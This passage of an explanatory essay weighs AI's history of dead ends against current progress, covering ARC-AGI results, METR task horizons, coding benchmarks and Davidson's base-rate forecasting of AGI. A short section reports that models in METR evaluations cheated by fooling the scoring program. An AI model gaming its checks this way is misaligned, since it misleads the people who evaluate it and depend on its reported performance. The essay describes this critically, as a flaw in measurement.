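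Even Go programs that normally beat professionals have had weaknesses that their results did not reveal. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against one such program by slowly surrounding a large group of stones, a tactic that a human opponent would have noticed. Researchers had found the tactic by training another program to exploit the Go program's weaknesses.

### Self-driving cars

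McCarthy explained early on why driving would be difficult to automate. Automatic aircraft landing systems worked well because they had radio signals and a straight, clear runway. Landing on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI, and driving a car in an uncontrolled environment would be even harder.

In 1995 a computer from Carnegie Mellon University steered a van for about 98% of a journey across the United States, while two researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. People had to steer for the other 50 or so miles of a trip of under 3,000. American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for every road death. Needing a person to steer is a different kind of failure from a fatal crash, but the comparison shows that a system can steer for nearly all of a journey and still be far from replacing a driver.

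In 2004 no vehicle got further than eight miles in a desert race of about 140 miles organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Five finished a similar course the next year. By the middle of the 2010s, companies and newspapers were predicting self-driving cars for 2020, and one article that Mitchell cites put the number at ten million. The cars were not ready by then, largely because there is no end to the unusual situations that arise on streets, and a car has to handle even the rare ones safely. Several companies gave up. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in 2024, a year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

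Other companies kept going. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By early 2026 it was providing several hundred thousand paid rides a week in a handful of American metropolitan areas. Its cars cannot yet go everywhere a person can. They stay within areas that the company has mapped in detail, and remote staff can guide them when the software requests help. Self-driving cars were a good example in 2021 of an early success that had led to disappointment, but five years later they look more like an example of Bar-Hillel's long second step.

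### The cases compared

In the table, "general systems" means systems that do many different tasks, such as large language models.

| Case | Did the original method reach its own goal? | Did it feed later general systems? | Could observers have told at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based machine translation | No, though other methods later did for many uses | Only indirectly, since translation research produced the Transformer | In part. Bar-Hillel identified the obstacle but thought it permanent |
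| General Problem Solver | No | Very little, though planning software uses similar ideas | In part. People had to describe each problem for it |
| SHRDLU | Only in its blocks world | Very little | In part. The limits were plain, but not whether more knowledge would remove them |
| Expert systems | Yes in narrow fields, no for broader expertise | Very little | Largely. McDermott and McCarthy both gave warnings in 1984 |
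| Neural networks | Yes, with more layers, data and computation | Yes | No. Leading experts expected little from them |
| Computer Go | Not with search alone, but yes with learning added | In part, through work on reinforcement learning | No. Many expected a much longer wait |
| Self-driving cars | In part, within mapped areas | Little so far | In part. The difficulty was visible, but not how long it would last |

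Observers were better at identifying what AI programs lacked than at judging whether anyone could supply it. Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and McCarthy all accurately described real gaps, but their views about what it would take to fill them have not held up well.

### Why the list gives no success rate

These cases are on the list because they are famous, so a count of the rows, such as one early success in seven leading to general systems, is not a reliable estimate of the overall rate. Suppose researchers pursued 100 lines of work, of which 10 succeeded and 90 failed, and historians remember five of each. The list would suggest a success rate of 50% when the true rate was 10%. A writer who collects cases of broken promises would instead underestimate the success rate.

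Many failures also leave no record. White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, recalls Dreyfus's complaint that nobody on one stalled robot project had published an account of what went wrong. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had taken part, blamed a shortage of graduate students. If he was right, the project is weak evidence about whether its approach could have worked, and perhaps should not be counted as a dead end.

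The answer also depends on when one counts. In 2000, nearly every row of the table would have recorded a failure, apart from expert systems in narrow fields. The entries for translation, neural networks, Go and cars have changed since. Some of the remaining failures might change too, so a failure in the table shows only that a method has not succeeded yet. McCarthy listed sequence extrapolation among the approaches that researchers had explored and "tentatively rejected" by the early 1970s. A language model that predicts the next word does something similar, with methods and amounts of data that nobody had at the time.

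It is also unclear what counts as one case. Neural networks could be a single line of research that took over fifty years to succeed, or two dead ends, the perceptron and the small networks of the 1980s, followed by a success. Whether the perceptron was a near-success depends on this choice and on deep learning's success in 2012. If deep learning had failed, the Navy's demonstration of the perceptron would now be just another example of hype.

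These cases can still refute general claims. Neural networks succeeded after decades of poor results, so such a record does not prove that a method is a dead end. Striking results also do not prove that a method will extend more widely, since SHRDLU's methods did not.

### The "Bitter Lesson" and the "Hardware Lottery"

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that these outcomes fit a pattern. Researchers like to build their own knowledge of a subject into programs, which helps at first but later limits progress. In the long run, general methods that can use more computation win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that scale with computation, and cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it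 grows a thousandfold in twenty years and a millionfold in forty, the factor Papert accused Dreyfus of ignoring.

If Sutton is right, the search for AGI is easier than one would expect from the number of possible designs, because researchers can set aside the many that depend on hand-written knowledge and concentrate on those that improve with scale. His account fits SHRDLU, expert systems and rule-based translation well, and explains why McCarthy was wrong about chess.

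Sutton's "bitter lesson" fits the General Problem Solver (GPS) less well. GPS was a general method based on search, the kind Sutton favours, but it failed. Exhaustive search in Go made almost no progress even with as much computation as anyone could provide. The successful Go programs needed a different kind of search and a good way to learn, and no one could have identified either from the rule that computation wins. Winning methods also tend to contain some human knowledge. The 2012 ImageNet network, for example, was convolutional, which gave it an inductive bias suited to photographs. The lesson narrows the search space but gives no guidance on where to look in what remains.

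Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, gave a different explanation in her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery". She argued that an idea may beat a better one because it suits the available hardware and software. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple calculations that can run at the same time, but most computers before about 2010 were built to do one thing after another very quickly. Graphics chips happened to suit neural networks. In one of Hooker's examples, a 2012 experiment used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to learn to recognise cats, among other things. A year later, another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

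Dreyfus's own book contains an older example. In the 1830s Charles Babbage designed a machine with the logic of a modern computer, but he had to represent digits by the positions of cogwheels and never finished it. Electrical switches made practical computers possible a century later, although his design had been a dead end by any test available in 1850.

Sutton and Hooker agree about neural networks but disagree about why today's methods lead. Sutton attributes their lead to good use of computation, but in Hooker's view they may lead partly because companies now design chips for them, which makes every unusual alternative slow and expensive to test. If Hooker is right, AI research could be stuck at a local optimum created partly by hardware. The same problem affects the Transformer comparisons, because the rival designs ran on hardware that suits the Transformer.

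Hooker's explanation is easy to abuse, because the supporters of any failed idea can blame the machines. Sometimes the excuse can be checked. SHRDLU would run easily on a modern laptop, but it could still discuss only blocks. Computers are now many millions of times as powerful as those of 1957, and nobody has made GPS general. Slow hardware therefore did not hold these two programs back. The same check does not work for ideas that need a kind of chip nobody makes. Someone who takes Hooker seriously would have to pay for such chips before knowing whether the ideas are any good, and most of the ideas probably are not.

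## Whether the successes of current systems carry over

The history of earlier methods doesn't show whether large language models lead to AGI or to another dead end. Several prominent researchers argued in 2025 and 2026 that they are a dead end, while the models kept improving on tests whose designers had expected them to fail.

### The case that language models are a dead end

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers language models a dead end, Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* reproduces a clip that circulated in September 2026, in which he rules out reaching AGI "by just scaling LLMs". He left Meta to build "world models" at his start-up, AMI. A world model learns to predict what will happen in an environment, including the effects of its own actions.

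One of LeCun's arguments compares a language model with a small child. According to Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, a typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, has received about 115 terabytes. The child has therefore received more data, and it came from a physical world that text only partly describes. LeCun concludes that more text won't supply what is missing.

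Bytes are a poor measure of what anyone can learn, though, because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next. People who are blind from birth receive far less data and still develop normal intelligence. Companies also now train their models on images and video. LeCun answers that a system should only have to predict an abstract summary of a scene, not every detail, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. This proposal for a better inductive bias may be right, but no world model has yet matched language models over a comparable range of tasks.

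Rich Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" some people cite in support of language models, has a different objection. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said they learn what a person would say, not what will happen. A model that predicts text has no goal in the outside world, so nothing that happens there can correct it. Sutton thinks intelligence requires a system that acts, observes the consequences and keeps learning from them, but companies normally fix a language model's parameters before they release it.

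The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases like their training examples but fail on others. In June 2025 he cited a study by researchers at Apple, who gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another. The models solved small versions but failed completely at around ten discs, although the same short procedure works for any number of discs. Critics replied that ten discs take 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 moves, and that the models had to write out every one. Most people would also make a mistake in such a list. The study also included river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

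### The case that scaling will keep working

Those who expect further progress point out that companies no longer train models only to predict text. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes two periods of scaling. From 2019 to 2024, models improved mainly because companies used more data and computation to train them on text. Then came reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies train them by reinforcement learning:

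1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code.
2. Have the model write many attempts, each with its reasoning.
3. Run the program to find out which attempts succeeded.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to make the successful reasoning more likely, and repeat with other problems.

Reinforcement learning partly answers Sutton, since it gives the model a goal and lets it learn from its failures, at least during training. Training on text still matters because it supplies the inductive bias that makes the later search feasible. If a model trained on text solves a problem in one of 64 attempts, reinforcement learning has a success to build on. A model that produced random characters would practically never succeed, so it would learn nothing.

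Optimists argue that researchers can keep extending this method to new kinds of work, and that habits such as checking one's answers carry over between them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper accepts that the method works wherever the model already knows the field and a program can check the results, but treats the need for prior knowledge as a limit, because people can reason about things they know little about. On that view, companies have to pay for data and checking programs in each new field, and the models still adapt poorly to fields that nobody has prepared. An optimist can reply that if companies prepared enough fields, the resulting system could still meet the definition of AGI given at the start.

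The paper's best-known contributor, François Chollet, has himself been a leading sceptic. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls a 2024 podcast in which Chollet called language models a dead end for AGI and said that OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years. Reasoning models have since done much better than those remarks would suggest, but according to Chollet's paper, models trained only on text still do badly on his first test.

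Whether he was wrong depends on what counts as extending a language model, since reasoning models add a new kind of training to an old architecture. LeCun's claim about "just scaling" similarly depends on what counts as scaling. If someone reaches AGI with a language model plus reinforcement learning, memory and a component nobody has thought of yet, both sides could claim they were right.

### What misleading progress would look like

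Asking whether a higher test score reflects better general reasoning is more useful than asking what to call the systems. Suppose a company trains a model on puzzles, and the model's score on a puzzle test rises from 10% to 90%. If the model has become better at reasoning in general, it should also improve at unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, fail less often at tasks it could already do sometimes, and be more useful for work that requires reasoning. If it has only learnt tricks that suit the test, its score can rise without these other improvements.

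A model can fail this check for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a hospital taking years to adopt a useful tool. The check can expose misleading scores, but passing it doesn't show that a line of research will lead to AGI. In Brooks's analogy, aeroplanes got better at reaching almost every place on Earth but still couldn't reach the Moon.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. In the first, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per task. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format, but its tasks combine several rules, and people need about five minutes for each.

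| Test | Launch | An early AI score | A later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 competition) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 competition) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at launch) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, Standard harness) |

The 2020 winner tried combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% by continuing to train its model during the test, and at the end of that year an early version of OpenAI's o3 reached 75%. That took about $200 of computation per task, according to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)*. Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got the same score for 49 cents per task.

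Progress on ARC-AGI-2 took less time. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the competition and that the best scored 24%. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, announced the results, the best commercial model it had verified scored 37.6%. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

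ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small video games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, over at least six levels. For each level that a system finishes, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that, at launch, "human actions" meant the number used by the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that needs ten times as many actions earns 1% instead of 10%.

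This formula exaggerates poor performance, but the first models also scored low because they rarely finished levels. ARC Prize planned to stop any system that used five times as many actions as a person. Under that limit, a finished level earns at least 4%, so a system that scores 0.5% overall can have finished at most an eighth of the levels, weighted by their importance.

When ARC Prize revised its paper in April, it updated the best score on ARC-AGI-3 to 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Progress was slow for a few months and then very fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, Opus 5 30.2%, and, in September, GPT-6 Astra 62.7%.

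### Why 99.9% is not comparable with 62.7%

Many reports gave Astra's score as 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can write notes to itself, but it loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results for the same model, so the gap between them measures the benefit of better memory, not an improvement in AI. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

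The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. Sol's low score had puzzled OpenAI, which credited the same model with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes rerunning Sol with preserved reasoning and condensed memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3% for that run. With this kind of memory, the rise is from about 38% to nearly 100%, although OpenAI ran the Sol test itself.

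Chollet told critics that general settings available to every customer are fair, but harnesses built for this test are not. An earlier experiment supports this distinction. With a harness that people wrote for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra's memory settings contain nothing about the games, and they helped across the whole set. It seems reasonable to use 62.7% to compare models and to treat 99.9% as evidence of what Astra can do with the memory its customers get.

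With that memory, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. Astra's performance is evidence against the claim that language models can't learn anything new after training, since it had to work out each game's rules as it played. But what it learns this way stays in its notes and working memory, and its parameters don't change.

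### Fast progress on tests that models first failed

Models have progressed faster on each successive ARC-AGI test. ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for about five years, while models passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in about 16 months and reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in under six. In July the commentator Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the trend continued, models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year, and with the adapter they did so in two months.

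But the designers of each test looked for things that the models of the day couldn't do. Suppose there are 100 kinds of puzzle that people find easy, and models fail at 40 of them. Scores on a test built from those 40 will start near zero. If models fail at only 10 kinds two years later, they have gone from solving 60 kinds to solving 90. But scores on a new test built from those 10 will also start near zero. Comparing the two tests' launch scores would therefore show no improvement, while the rise from near zero to 75% on the first test would exaggerate it.

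It would help to know how hard it has become to find tasks that ordinary people can do and models can't. ARC Prize is planning tests that may cover open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves, both of which most people would struggle with. This may be because simpler tasks that models fail are getting harder to find, or just because ARC Prize finds these questions more interesting.

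Companies can also train on puzzles that resemble a test. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 task, Gemini 3 referred to the colours that the test assigns to numbers, although nobody had told it which colours those were. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that Gemini 3's training data probably contained a lot of ARC material. A model can generate millions of similar tasks and practise on them, so keeping the real questions secret is not enough to prevent this kind of preparation.

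Small specialised systems show how far such practice can go. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data. It solved 76% of the first test's public tasks, with training and solving together taking about four hours on one graphics processor, but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, got 13% on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks with a program search that uses no neural network. Since nobody would call either system generally intelligent, a high score from a system built for the test is weak evidence of generality. A high score from a general-purpose model is better evidence only if its makers didn't train it for the test.

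The most direct check on Opus 5 came from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 did about as well there as two other leading models, and it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but when a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his results can't show what data Anthropic used. Some of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 apparently did not carry over. We would learn more from testing Astra on Witness than from seeing it gain a few more points on ARC-AGI-3.

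In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, made its main index stricter. The new version includes many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, and Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. Those models may have been trained too closely on public tests, but a switch to tasks that favour expensive models would have a similar effect.

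### Task horizons and reliability

LeCun used to argue that a language model's small errors accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, all of 100 steps will be right only 37% of the time. METR measures something close to this by timing skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimating the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. This "50% horizon" was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. So either errors have become much rarer, or models have become better at noticing and correcting them.

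A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Suppose a model ran the same risk of failure in every minute of a task. Its 80% horizon would then be

log(0.8) / log(0.5) ≈ 0.32

times its 50% horizon, which in this case is about 93 minutes. The measured figure is much lower, so the model must be failing some short tasks for reasons other than their length, presumably because it lacks a skill they need. On the same assumption of constant risk, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

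Reliability seems to be improving at a similar pace, but from a lower level. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months, which is close to recent estimates for the 50% horizon. This counts against the view that models are merely getting luckier on long tasks. But reliability is becoming harder to measure, and METR says its current tasks can't give reliable values above 16 hours.

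METR's June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust. For example, a model might honestly complete 40 of 100 long tasks, fail 40, and fool the scoring program on the other 20. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if those tasks are left out. Cheating like this raises a model's score without making it better at the work, so the score is misleading in much the same way as the robot's distance from the goal in the maze.

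Models are also still unreliable about facts. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released in late October 2026, had the best score on a test of factual recall, 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). If the test is still scored like its first version, adding a point for each right answer, subtracting one for each wrong answer and giving no points for refusals, a model that answered every question would need to get 77% right to score 54. A model that got 54% right and declined the rest would get the same score and be much safer to use.

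### Coding scores and finished software

Programming is the best place to look for practical results, because companies have put so much effort into it. For a long time, the standard test was SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems from SWE-bench. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. These checks lower scores, but the audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises them. A very high score on such a test is suspicious, because a model that works out a correct solution may still fail a faulty check that a memorised answer would pass.

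Evidence from people's work is less encouraging than the test scores. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who took 19% longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Models have improved a lot since then. In early 2026 METR thought developers probably did work faster with AI, but it had trouble measuring the effect because many developers refused to work without AI.

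In a larger study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. One explanation is that writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 days, 36 of them spent on coding. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the release takes 77 days, so the team can produce 30% more releases. In that case, the models could be as good at coding as their scores suggest. Another explanation is that much of the extra code isn't worth releasing. The flat downloads fit this explanation a little better, but people also have limited time to try new software, however good it is.

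Google reports better results for its own model. It says Gemini 4 Argon increased code submissions by AI agents by more than 35% and reduced by nearly a third the share of changes that engineers had to undo, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*. Fewer undone changes would be a gain in reliability. But these are Google's claims about a product it sells, and code submissions are not finished software.

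Progress has partly carried over, contrary to any prediction that none would. Models now learn unfamiliar games, and their reliability has risen along with their peak performance, which is hard to explain if they were only memorising tests. But the gains are smaller on private tests than on tests that companies can prepare for, and smaller for software that people use than for code alone. A test score of 99.9% therefore doesn't measure how much human work a model can do.

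### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some people think the search for AGI is already over. In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in *Nature* that current language models are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. They pointed out that nobody has to be perfect or an expert in everything to count as intelligent. Astra's results in September led to more such claims, which Marcus disputed. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but said it was not claiming Astra is AGI, because ARC Prize's games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals.

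Much of this disagreement is about definitions. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. An EconoTimes article from the end of October 2026 about Astra's two results noted that the game scores do not show whether Astra meets this standard, and that OpenAI had not reported Astra's result on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks.

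The definition used here also has a condition on cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. Even if it had covered all 135 games that ARC Prize made, it would have cost $139 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each they completed, so Astra cost at least seven times as much as a person. If the price falls as fast as it did on ARC-AGI-1, where the cost of scoring 75% fell by a factor of 400 in under a year, Astra's successors will soon meet the cost condition for these games.

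## Base rates from technologies and unsolved problems

Forecasters who distrust current test scores as evidence can estimate when AGI will arrive from how long comparable efforts usually take. The most thorough study of this kind is Tom Davidson's from 2021, published by Coefficient Giving. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Once a year this person learns how many people are working on AI, how much computation they use and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should assign to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

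### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated an unknown chance from past trials alone by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials, then taking the share of successes. After *n* failures and no successes, the next trial has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. If each of 64 years of AI research counts as a failed trial, AGI has a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the next year and about a 20% chance of arriving within the next 16.

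Without the imaginary success, the record of no successes in 64 years would imply that AGI is impossible. But the rule initially assumes that every yearly chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which averages to 50%. It therefore implies that the people at Dartmouth had a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that quickly. An estimate that starts much too high will stay too high for a long time, even as failures bring it down.

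The rule's forecast also depends on how long each trial lasts, even though the forecaster's choice of trial length has no bearing on how hard AGI is to build. With one-year trials, the chance of AGI within the first ten years is 91%. It rises to 99% with one-month trials and falls to 83% with two-year trials.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the idea of imaginary trials but lets the forecaster choose four things:

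1. The first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first trial, before anyone has failed.
2. The number of "virtual successes", which sets how firmly the forecaster holds that estimate. With fewer of them, failures lower it faster.
3. The date from which failures count, usually 1956.
4. What counts as a trial, such as a year, or a given increase in research or computation.

Write the first-trial probability as 1/*N* and the number of virtual successes as *v*. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

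1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Davidson also uses one virtual success for most of his results, which makes the arithmetic easy. The chance that the next *m* years all fail is

(*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*) × (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1) × … × (*N* + *n* + *m* − 2)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). The chance of AGI within the next *m* years is therefore

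*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Davidson's central value for *N* is 300. With that value and 64 failed years by the end of 2020, the chance of success in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. If *N* is 3,000, the chance is 16/3,079, or 0.52%.

If no one has built AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed years. The table gives the resulting chances of AGI being built between 2027 and 2036.

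| First-trial probability | Chance, seen from 1956, that 70 years would all fail | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 59% | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 93% | 1/1,070 | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 98% | 1/3,070 | 0.3% |

Seventy years of failure greatly lower Laplace's estimate but hardly change one that started low. Someone who started at 1/300 already thought 70 failures in a row were likely, so they learn little from them. The fall from 4.2% to 2.6% mostly reflects the shorter time left before 2036.

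Davidson concludes that a long record of failure can't by itself justify a very low forecast. In his framework, anyone who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have expected, before research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

The number of virtual successes and the start date matter much less when the first-trial probability is low. At 1/300, using half a virtual success lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%, and using ten raises it to 5.1%. Counting failures from 2000 instead of 1956 gives 4.8%. Counting them from 5000 BC, on the view that people have always wanted to automate their work, gives 0.22%, but this gives a Bronze Age year the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by technological progress, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as only 139 trials, and the chance is 3.1%.

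### The four reference classes

Davidson's result therefore depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability, which he estimates from four reference classes. He chose some that suggest high values and some that suggest low ones, so that the result would not depend on a single favoured class.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
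| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies with a large potential impact that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

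Davidson lists 11 technologies and scientific advances in the class he finds most informative, and they took a median of 75 years. A supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, defines a technology as feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades. The cautious value of 1/300 gives AGI a 25% chance in its first century of research. The lower bound of 1/3,000 gives it 3%, which Davidson considers about the lowest reasonable figure for a central aim of a serious field.

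The technologies people were pursuing in 2020 help test whether an estimate is too optimistic. If ten fields each had a 5% chance of success every year, about four would succeed within a decade, and people would notice. Davidson expects fewer than half a technology per decade from ten such efforts. At a steady 1/100 a year, ten efforts would produce about one per decade, so his upper bound looks high unless earlier failures have already lowered the chances. He has very little confidence in these particular numbers.

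He assumes that there have been two transformative developments in history and that they are more likely in years with more technological progress. AGI is only one of the developments that might transform society next, so it must be less likely than a transformative development of any kind. This quantifies the common objection that AGI would be too momentous to be likely. But two cases are very few, and perhaps neither changed society as much as AGI would.

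Davidson settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability, though he says reasonable people could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a useful guide to the study, mistakenly gives his best guess for this probability as 4%, which is the resulting chance by 2036. Starting from 4% a year would have made that chance about 15%.

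### How the search-space argument enters

Suppose researchers test 1,000 designs a year without any guidance, and one design in 3 million works. The chance of success in the first year is then about 1/3,000. It is lower if working designs are rarer or researchers run fewer trials, and higher if they have good guidance. The search-space argument is therefore a case for a low first-trial probability in Davidson's framework.

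A sceptic who prefers 1/3,000 to 1/300 claims that the search is ten times as hard as Davidson's cautious reading of past technologies suggests, which could be true but needs an argument.

The absence of AGI so far barely helps to decide between the sceptic's value and Davidson's. Someone who gave the two equal weight in 1956 would, after 70 years of failure, give 55% to the sceptic's and 45% to Davidson's.

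Davidson's central value already allows for the possibility that the sceptic is right. It is an average over many possible yearly chances, with about 9.5% of the weight on chances below 1/3,000. In his final estimate, he also gives a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible. If a forecaster instead gives impossibility an initial weight of 20%, and the other 80% to a first-trial probability of 1/300, failure up to 2020 raises the weight on impossibility only to 23%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 3.2%, compared with 4.2% if impossibility gets no weight.

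Someone who started with a first-trial probability of 1/10 would have had to change their mind much more. The same failures would raise their weight on impossibility from 20% to 67%, leaving a 5.9% chance by 2036, compared with 7.9% if they had started at 1/50. Too much early optimism can therefore lead to a lower forecast later, because the long failure suggests that the goal can't be reached.

### Counting researchers and computation

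Counting each calendar year as one trial is crude, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. Under this definition, going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years has the same chance of producing AGI as going from 100,000 to 200,000. This suits a forecaster who doesn't know how much work AGI needs, even to within a factor of ten.

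American research as a whole grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and Davidson takes this as typical. AI research had been growing by about 11%, judging by the number of papers. Each year of AI research therefore counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 failures become 160 and the 16 years to 2036 become 40, so the chance is

40 / (300 + 160 + 40 − 1) = 8%.

The faster growth adds failures as well as future trials, which is why the chance only doubles.

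Computation has grown even faster. Davidson counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop one AI system as a trial. To choose a first-trial probability, he has to convert between research and computation. Over seven years, better methods cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet by a factor of 44, equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computation, while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. He therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

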